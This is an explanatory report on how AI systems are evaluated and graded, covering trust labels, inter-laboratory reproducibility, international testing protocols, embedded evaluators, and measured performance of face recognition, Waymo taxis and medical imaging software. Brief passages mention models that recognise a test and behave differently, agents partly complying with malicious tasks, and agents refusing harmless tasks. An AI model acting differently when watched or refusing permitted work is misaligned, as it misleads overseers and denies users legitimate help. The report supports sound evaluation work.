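The best argument for a single grade is that people will read it. A purchasing officer with ten bids is unlikely to study 17 benchmark results for each. MLCommons (2026) plans a risk label for "decision-makers and non-specialists", for uses including procurement, and Ghosh and colleagues want the overall AILuminate grade to help with simple questions such as whether to buy a system. A grade can also make companies compete on safety. The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes that comparable grades will put reputational pressure on companies when the market rewards profit over safety.

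Other products provide some support for this. In 1997, the European car-testing programme Euro NCAP gave the Rover 100 one star for protecting adults in a crash. Sales collapsed, and Rover soon stopped making the car. In a 2019 meta-analysis of food labelling, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues found that labels reduced people's energy intake by about 7%, and that manufacturers cut artificial trans fat in their products by about 64% and sodium by about 9%. A label can therefore have much of its effect by changing what manufacturers make, even if many shoppers ignore it.

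But makers improve what the grade measures. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened that side. Four years later, the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. An AI developer could similarly focus on the 25 cheating scenarios or the 12 AILuminate categories, and its grade would rise faster than its safety.

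Grades also bunch at the top as products improve. So many appliances reached an A on the European Union's energy label that the EU added A+, A++ and A+++. In 2021 it returned to an A-to-G scale with stricter limits for several types of product. AI products improve much faster than appliances, so a regulator would have to tighten the limits often and explain to the public each time why a product that earned an A last year now gets a C.

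The most serious risk of a single grade is that people stop checking the evidence behind it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors bought mortgage securities because rating agencies had given them the top grade, AAA. The companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings. The US government's inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Regulators had made matters worse by writing the ratings into their rules, for example on how much capital a bank needed. In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to remove such references.

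AI trust levels share some of these weaknesses. Vendors often pay for the assessment, buyers can't easily check it, and one mistaken assumption can affect every product with the same grade. People eventually found out that the mortgage ratings were wrong because the ratings referred to an outcome, whether investors would get their money back. A score built from documentation doesn't refer to an outcome, so people may never find out if it is wrong.

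### Minimums with a published profile

A regulator can keep some of the benefits of a grade without deciding how many points of accuracy a point of robustness is worth. It can set a minimum for each property, reject any product that misses one, and publish all the results for those that pass. With a minimum of 70 on each of the three tests, System A fails because the 95% range for its robustness runs from about 50 to just under 70. System B passes because all three of its ranges are above 70.

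The minimums are value judgements too, but easier to argue about than weights. A patients' group can say that a minimum of 70% of reworded notes is too low, but it would struggle to explain why robustness should have a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.25.

A good product can miss a minimum by chance, and the risk grows with the number of tests. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 60% chance of passing them all. The regulator should therefore keep the list of tests short and use enough cases on each. Minimums also give vendors no reason to exceed them. Publishing the results helps, although newspapers will probably add them up into a ranking anyway, without considering how much weight each test should get.

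Euro NCAP combined the two approaches when it introduced an overall star rating in 2009. It calculated a weighted total but also set a minimum score in each of four areas for each star level, so a car that was dangerous to pedestrians couldn't earn five stars, however well it protected the driver.

The invented triage assistant could get its letter in a similar way, without weights. Each level would have its own minimums, and the assistant would get the highest level for which it met every minimum.

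| Requirement | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients marked "can wait" who need urgent care, at most | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Reworded notes with the same marking, at least | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Paired notes with the same marking, at least | 70% | 80% | 90% |

An assistant that wrongly marked only 1 patient in 5,000 but kept the same marking for just 75% of notes when they were reworded would be at level C. The published results would show the hospital manager why, and a hospital whose nurses all used a standard form might reasonably buy it anyway. To show the error rate for level A, a vendor would have to test its assistant on about 15,000 patients without a failure, five times as many as for level C. A small vendor with an excellent assistant might be unable to afford that test, so a C could mean a mediocre assistant or a good one that nobody has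 tested enough. The regulator should publish the number of patients next to the letter.

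## Getting different testers to the same result

If one laboratory rates the invented triage assistant at level B and another rates the same version at level C, a hospital manager can't tell which rating to trust, and the vendor will advertise level B.

The vendor could even hire several laboratories and publish only the best result. Level B requires the assistant to give the same marking for at least 80% of reworded notes. Suppose the true figure is 78%, and laboratories' results vary around it with a standard deviation of 4 points because each laboratory writes its own notes and chooses its own settings. Any one laboratory then has a 31% chance of reporting 80% or more. If the vendor hires three, the chance that at least one does so is 67%.

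A laboratory can't discover this problem by repeating its own test. If s is the standard deviation of a set of results, 95% of pairs differ by less than:

*1.96 × √2 × s*

If one laboratory's repeated results have a standard deviation of 1 point, two of them will seldom differ by more than 3 points. If results from different laboratories have a standard deviation of 4 points, two of them can differ by 10. A laboratory could therefore honestly report a small margin of error based on its own repeated results and still mislead a regulator who wanted to know what another competent tester would find.

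### How blood tests came to agree

Medical laboratories had the same problem with HbA1c, the share of a patient's haemoglobin that has sugar attached. Doctors usually diagnose diabetes at 6.5%. In the early 1990s, laboratories could report quite different figures for the same blood because manufacturers' tests worked differently. A large American trial showed in 1993 that lowering HbA1c prevented complications, but doctors could apply its targets only if their laboratory's results matched the trial's.

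In 1996, a national programme began certifying manufacturers' tests against the method used in the trial. The College of American Pathologists also sends laboratories samples of the same blood and checks whether their results fall within 6% of the reference value. Results still differ slightly between laboratories, but doctors know how much difference to expect. For a true value of 6.5%, an acceptable result is anything from about 6.1% to 6.9%.

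AI testing has only parts of this system.

| Tool | In blood testing | For general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written protocol | Fixed steps for handling and measuring a sample | Voluntary guidance, mostly for automated tests of models |
| Reference material | Blood with a known value | No agreed equivalent |
| Comparison between laboratories | Many laboratories regularly test the same blood | A few joint exercises by government institutes |
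| Accreditation | An outside body inspects a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods | Minimum conditions written by evaluators, but no established inspection scheme |

A frozen model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, could serve as a reference material. Several laboratories would agree on its score on a given test, and a new laboratory would have to reproduce that score before testing a product. This check would reveal faulty software or unusual settings, but it wouldn't show whether the test measures anything useful. The laboratories would also need a new reference model once the old one became too weak to resemble the products on sale.

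The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include the research organisations METR, RAND and Transluce, has written minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed the key provisions. The conditions could become the basis for accreditation if someone outside the profession checked that evaluators met them.

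### The international network's protocol

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside testers. The network's members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, including CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations of language models, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. It assumes that the tester is using existing tests.

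The tester first states the purpose, since comparing two models may call for different tests from assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The tester then defines the construct precisely, including what it excludes and which components need separate scores, and explains why the chosen tasks and measures fit that definition.

The tester chooses tests by surveying public benchmarks and reading individual items where possible. Tests that nearly every model passes or fails are of little use for comparing models. The tester also checks whether models may have trained on the items and calculates how many items are needed to detect a difference that matters. The Network warns that automated marking can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

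The protocol sets out which items to use, how to present them and how to score the answers. The Network wants every model scored the same way, but it lets testers vary the prompts when they want to find the best each model can do. Varying the prompts is sensible, because a prompt that confuses a model reveals little about its ability. But two testers can then get different scores for the same model because one is better at writing prompts.

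Adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities is called capability elicitation. Testers should do this on items that don't count toward the final score. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. A 500-case test would then leave 100 to 150 cases for the score. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error would be about ±5 to ±6 points, compared with ±2.6 for all 500. The Network notes that large tests can use a smaller share for tuning. A laboratory testing the frozen triage assistant shouldn't tune it at all, because the hospitals will use the vendor's instructions.

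Testers also have to record the settings, such as the temperature, how much reasoning the model may do, which company's servers ran it and whether its safeguards were on. The rule for combining repeated attempts can matter more than any of these. Suppose a model solves each problem 30% of the time and gets five independent attempts. From the same answers, one tester could report the average score of 30%, another could report 83% by counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, and a third could report 16% by requiring a majority of attempts to succeed.

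The tester first runs the evaluation on a few items to catch mistakes before running it in full. The tester labels each version of the test and keeps complete logs, including the AI grader's decisions. Someone should read a sample of the logs for signs that the model misunderstood a question, found the answers online or recognised that it was being tested.

The Network also advises testers to check that early results roughly match the developer's or other published scores, and to investigate large differences. This can expose a faulty set-up. But testers who look for mistakes only when their results differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

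The guidance leaves out:

- building new evaluations
- interpreting the results
- testing agents, although many of the same practices apply to them
- testing safeguards by attacking them
- measuring propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- having experts judge whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level
- uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to do a task
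- open-world evaluations, an emerging method that tries models on messier tasks than a benchmark contains

A laboratory could follow the guidance to run 500 existing triage cases, but the guidance doesn't cover writing the cases, watching nurses use the advice or deciding whether 90% is good enough. The Network plans further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

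### What evaluators already agree on

The Network had settled some of the principles in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement:

1. Set clear objectives before testing.
2. Describe the methods openly enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Match the settings to the purpose, whether that is the model's best performance or ordinary use.
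4. Check the quality of both the design and the results.
5. Report each evaluation separately.
6. Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
7. Strengthen validity, for example by stating uncertainty and using realistic conditions.
8. Consider different languages and cultures.

Two laboratories could follow all eight and still put the triage assistant at different levels, because none of them fixes the cases or the scoring rule. Members also left five questions open:

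- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured property could lead to harm
- what to prioritise on a limited budget
- what to publish and what to keep secret
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole systems as well as models

Individual members have since proposed answers to some of these questions. France's institute recommends working out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then starting with light tests. Singapore's institute discusses how to build realistic environments for testing a whole system and how to combine fixed rules, AI graders and people.

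NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the main source for the Network's guidance. CAISI had already released it as a draft for public comment when the Network announced its eight points in February, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The guidance takes its three aims for a protocol from the draft: comparable results, conditions that resemble real use, and controlled costs. These aims conflict. A test that uses each hospital's own note format is realistic but hard to compare across hospitals, and running a standardized test as well costs more. The Network refers testers to the draft for more detail on settings and code, and for problems specific to agents, such as how to isolate an agent from other computers during a test.

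Researchers have also looked for agreement outside government through the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, a preregistered Delphi project that sought participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation methods that supplied material for a Delphi study still in progress at the time. A list of practices that such varied groups accepted would be a good starting point for a standard. Somebody would still have to test whether the practices bring results closer together, by giving the same system to laboratories that follow them and laboratories that don't.

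### When institutes tested the same models

The Network has run three joint exercises. In the first, in 2024, members tested one model on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, and compared their methods, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network's earlier name) reported. The second covered two open-weight models in ten languages and included 6,000 newly translated prompts, according to the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

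The third exercise came closest to a comparison between laboratories. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open-weight models, "E" and "F", on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks and Intercode has 79 tasks. All three institutes started from the same set-up, with ten attempts per task, and then each varied different settings. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report these effects:

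| What the institutes changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The largest effect, with Cybench much harder for both models |
| Temperature | Higher values made model E worse but didn't affect model F |
| Instructions to the agent | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
| Doubling the limit on text processed | Almost no improvement for model E on Cybench |

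The last result is surprising because model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, and a tester who saw only that figure might have blamed the limit for those failures. Model F usually quit long before reaching the limit.

The choice of benchmark could therefore change a level more than most of the settings did. But other models and tests may be more sensitive to the settings. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI found scores shift with the wording of prompts, the temperature and the testing software, and most of all with the company whose servers run the model. So a laboratory can't safely leave a setting out of its report just because it made no difference to model F.

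Another part of the exercise tested whether agents would leak private data or help with fraud, in English and eight other languages. Much of the disagreement was over what counted as a failure. For example, an agent that sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name passes only if that is considered harmless. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished. The two AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and language.

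The institutes also counted refusing a harmless task as a failure. A tester concerned only with leaks might have passed the same refusal, since no data got out. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on the criteria for each ambiguous task in advance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) have continued this work with a joint test of how agents handle sensitive data in ordinary use.

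None of this shows how far laboratories would differ if they worked alone, because the three institutes agreed on a set-up beforehand. That was the right way to study the settings, but a regulator could estimate the differences between laboratories by sending several of them the same frozen triage assistant and the same written protocol, and forbidding them to confer until all had reported. If their results had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a single laboratory couldn't reliably distinguish 78% from 80%.

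### Publishing the answers as well as the score

Total scores seldom show why two laboratories disagree. Suppose one gives the triage assistant 90% on 500 shared cases and the other gives it 84%, a difference of 30 cases. If both publish their results case by case, someone may find that all 30 cases lack a blood-pressure reading, and that the second laboratory counted "can wait" as wrong whenever the reading was missing. The laboratories can then discuss that rule. If the 30 cases have nothing in common, the cause may be random variation or a difference in how the laboratories ran the assistant.

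*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish item-level data by default, including each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Every evaluation already produces this information, but researchers usually discard it after calculating the average score. To show that sharing it is practical, the paper presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, all in one format.

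The data would also help researchers check the tests. In one comparison, newer models scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, than older models had on MMLU, its easier predecessor. The averages can't show whether the newer models were more capable or had seen the questions in training. Results on individual questions might help. If a model did far better on old public questions than on equally hard new ones, it may have seen the old ones in training.

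The main objection is that publishing test items lets developers train on them. Canada's AI safety institute recommends holding back a large share of the items for this reason, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian innovation ministry. It also wants evaluators to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. Otherwise, evaluators should disclose:

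- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to
- the method
- the version and settings of the system
- the uncertainty and other limits of the results
- any conflicts of interest

The institute distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and developers need to see. The same distinction could work for the triage assistant. The laboratory would publish its method and totals, and give the regulator every case and answer in confidence. A second laboratory appointed by the regulator could then check the work immediately.

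### Who is building the capacity to test

CAISI has a larger role in this work than most institutes. It hosted the San Diego meeting and wrote the software that the joint exercise used to run Cybench. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. If politicians could influence which results the centre publishes, regulators in other countries would have more reason to repeat its tests.

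Outside laboratories can't check a test result without knowing how it was obtained, though some secrecy is reasonable for tests involving weapons. The US government has a secret framework for evaluating which leading models companies can release, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued to find out what was in it and obtained 132 pages of records, but Marcus says they revealed very little.

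NIST also runs a research centre with Carnegie Mellon University. According to the university's *Our Approach*, the centre wants engineers to plan for testing from the start, so that they produce evidence along with the system. In the triage example, the vendor could build in a way to replay old cases on each new version, which would save later testers work.

Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, has a Centre for AI Measurement and long experience with the standards and comparisons that other industries rely on. Hoffmann's *Getting the Measure of AI* sets out five principles from a report the laboratory published in March 2026. For instance, evaluators should judge an AI system by its intended purpose and the consequences of failure, and should measure real-world outcomes instead of models alone. These principles fit the triage assistant well, but a laboratory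 testing it would still need reference cases, or an agreed score for a reference system, to check its results against.

In the United States, the TEST AI Act would direct NIST to work with the Department of Energy on testbeds, shared facilities for testing AI systems. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2024, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it, so the bill has to start again in a new Congress. Shared facilities would help small laboratories most, because they may not be able to afford the computing power to repeat a large company's tests.

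### Who pays the testers

A laboratory that depends on vendors for its income has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote its evaluations. Companies use the results as advertising and as evidence for or against regulation. The European Commission has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be (*Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

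Disclosing who paid, as the Canadian institute recommends, helps readers judge a report but doesn't remove the incentive to please the payer. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how testers are chosen, paid and checked might. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) had auditors assigned at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the change in payment alone.

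A health regulator could similarly charge every triage vendor a fee, choose the laboratory itself and have a second laboratory repeat a sample of the tests. This would also prevent vendors from shopping for grades. Such a system would be harder to set up for the most advanced models, because few organisations have the skills to test them and some of those already work for the developers.

### What testers may see and publish

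Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally.
- Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
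- A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Apollo, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this, but its first two reasons hold regardless of who gives them. Testing a finished model can't show whether anyone was monitoring it six months earlier.

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced embedded evaluators in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says six METR staff have employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

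| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR, less for other evaluators | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a separate commitment, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

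OpenAI's reason for redacting reports is confidentiality, and developers do have information worth protecting, such as customers' data, unreleased research and security flaws they haven't fixed yet. Each additional person with access could leak it. Delaying publication may also give a company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. But a company could also use redactions and delays to hide an embarrassing finding. A regulator could ask to see the full report in confidence and require the public version to state where the company removed something and why.

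Even generous access doesn't guarantee useful results, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator could spend months inside a company, read thousands of documents and come away with a good impression of the staff, but a regulator can't use that impression to decide whether a model is safe enough for a particular job. To support that decision, the evaluator would have to state a claim in advance, say what result would count against it and record the evidence.

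Embedded evaluation also makes results harder to reproduce. If only one team may see a company's internal records, nobody else can check its conclusions. The company could let a second team examine the same records and answer the same questions before reading the first team's report. This would double the number of outsiders with access, so it may be practical only for the few findings that a decision depends on.

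## Fields where regulators already rely on measured AI performance

In a few narrow domains, the science of measuring AI is already good enough for officials to use. They can find out how often a face-recognition program confuses two travellers, how often one company's driverless taxis injure somebody, and how often a program misses eye disease in a photograph of the retina. Officials can infer little from these figures about how the same technology performs elsewhere, and even within these domains the figures omit things they need to know.

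### Face recognition

A border gate compares a traveller's face one-to-one with the photograph in the passport. Police usually run a one-to-many search, in which software compares a picture of an unknown person with a gallery of perhaps millions. NIST tests both kinds in its continuing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers never see. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a main collection of 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people.

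Face recognition tests have right answers because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but NIST still has to keep checking its images. Every algorithm's miss rate fell after NIST (2021) removed pictures that didn't belong in its mugshot test, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person.

The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a pair counts as a match. A false match accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match rejects two photographs of the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches, so NIST fixes the rate of one error and reports the other. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the one-to-one test includes more than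 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs rejected 1.08% of pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that accepted one in a million pairs showing different people.

One in a million sounds negligible, but in a search it applies to every face in the gallery. If f is the false match rate and N the number of faces, the chance of at least one false match is roughly:

*1 − (1 − f)ᴺ*

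The chance of a false match is about 1 in 2,400 for a flight with 420 passengers. A search of a police gallery of 10 million would return ten false matches on average, so at least one is almost certain. Operators of large galleries therefore set a higher threshold, which makes them miss more of the people they are looking for.

For searches, NIST (2019) reports how often the software misses someone who is in the gallery and how often it returns a match for someone who isn't. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of only 0.15% for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. NIST also separates "identification", which uses a threshold, from "investigation", which doesn't. In an investigation, the software always returns its closest candidates, so a human has to notice if the right person isn't in the gallery.

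Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In a separate 2019 report on 189 algorithms, NIST kept each algorithm's threshold the same for everyone and counted false matches by group. Many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A hundredfold difference would raise a false match rate of one in a million to one in 10,000. On a flight where all 420 passengers belonged to the affected group, the chance of a false match would rise from 1 in 2,400 to about 1 in 24. Some algorithms showed much smaller differences, so buyers can use the results by group to avoid the worst ones.

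NIST sets no pass mark for face recognition, so agencies use its results to choose suppliers and then decide for themselves what error they can accept. NIST has also simulated the boarding of flights, and found in 2021 that the best algorithms recognised at least 99.5% of passengers from a single stored photograph. For a human baseline, officials have a 2014 study by David White and colleagues, which found that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed the wrong person.

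NIST's results are a poor guide to how well face recognition works when police search with bad pictures. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had no part in. They had run a search with a blurry still from a shop's security video, and a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft had then picked him out of a set of photographs. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a face-recognition result alone. NIST's tests can't measure how often detectives treat a candidate as a suspect, or how often a witness confirms the software's mistake. No accuracy figure covers searches that use a photograph of someone else, such as the one New York detectives ran with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson because they thought the suspect looked like him.

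Police can commission tests of the AI systems they use. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition with a watchlist of 10,000 faces. At one threshold, about 1 passer-by in 6,000 set off a false alert. At a lower threshold, Black people were more likely than others to set one off. The police could therefore choose a threshold knowing how it would affect passers-by.

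### Driverless cars

The basic measure for driverless cars is crashes per million miles. The latest figures from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
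| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo counts every serious crash its cars are in, whoever caused it. The 95% figure implies about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With only three crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, but chance can't explain a gap that large.

Waymo's website uses methods from peer-reviewed papers, but the peer-reviewed results cover fewer miles than the site does. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human rate (95% interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers. A later Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, extends to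 127 million miles and found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., so a fair benchmark has to account for the hours when the taxis work. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a reprint of a company blog post, reported in July 2026 that a journal had accepted two new Waymo studies, probably including this one.

Most of these analyses come from the company that benefits from them. A commentator quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* agreed that outside work would be more credible, but said that "no one else has picked up the baton". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has since done its own analysis. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports themselves and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's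 driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06, and their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The science supports the claim that Waymo's taxis have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers on the surface streets where they have operated. It doesn't support the same claim about other companies, because US regulators require crash reports from all of them but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says there is no common yardstick as a result. Without mileage, officials can't tell whether a fleet has few crashes because it is safe or because it is small.

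### Disputes over the human baseline

The size of the benefit depends on the human injury rate used for comparison. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

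Location matters more. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But its reduction relative to human drivers is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, because the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the streets where its taxis drive most. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, the smallest in the three cities with the most driving. Both analyses favour Waymo, but they also cover different years and kinds of crash, so the choice of streets may not explain the whole gap.

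Injury figures are harder to interpret because a taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers crashes above a minimum severity across all operators. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers'. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's airbag results, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

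Jang also found that an AI model tended to follow the operators' framing when it used their written descriptions to determine which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7 of them.

Some people would compare Waymo with better-than-average drivers, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a stricter standard that Waymo also uses, an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road. Researchers can simulate how that driver would respond in a given conflict, but they can't calculate a crash rate because they can't count the miles such drivers travel.

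Professional drivers are a more practical comparison. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) describes a July 2026 New York report that put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire drivers. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The current summary, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, describes Waymo's record as encouraging but still calls for a comparison with professional drivers. That request is sensible, since a robotaxi replaces a taxi driver more often than it replaces a drunk or inexperienced driver. The comparison needs crash data that use the same definition of "serious" for both fleets.

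Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers on this measure, as RAND's mileage calculation would predict. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars. Human drivers in the same areas had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have 1.1 on average over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo itself says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about fatalities.

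Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet. In November 2026, US regulators opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that Waymo had already issued a software fix, that most of the reported incidents came after it, and that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Driving past a stopped school bus changes the crash rate only if it causes a crash, so regulators need violation reports as well as crash rates.

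### Medical imaging devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, the legal scholar Timo Minssen says in Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Most analyse images. Makers usually use the 510(k) route to market, showing that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This can require little new evidence about patients.

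The evidence the FDA expects depends on what the device does. Some software moves scans with suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's queue, and its makers typically report sensitivity and specificity on stored scans and how quickly the alert arrives. For software that marks suspicious spots, makers often run a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without the software.

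IDx-DR, the eye-disease program that the FDA authorised in 2018, needed stronger evidence because no specialist checks its answer. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care clinics. A separate centre graded more detailed photographs of the same eyes to supply the right answers. The researchers had preset targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the program reached 87.2% and 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

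Neither number measures whether patients kept their sight, which also depends on whether those with a positive result see a specialist and receive a treatment that works. Sensitivity is what drug regulators call a surrogate endpoint, a quick measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. In the same Microsoft podcast, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives the example of judging a cancer drug by tumour size instead of waiting to see who survives.

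Surrogates can mislead badly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed certain drugs after heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. A randomised trial then found that patients who took two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

Software for breast screening also disappointed, though less badly. In 1998, the FDA approved the first software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and most American clinics eventually used such programs. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, which suggests that clinics had paid for years for programs that didn't help radiologists.

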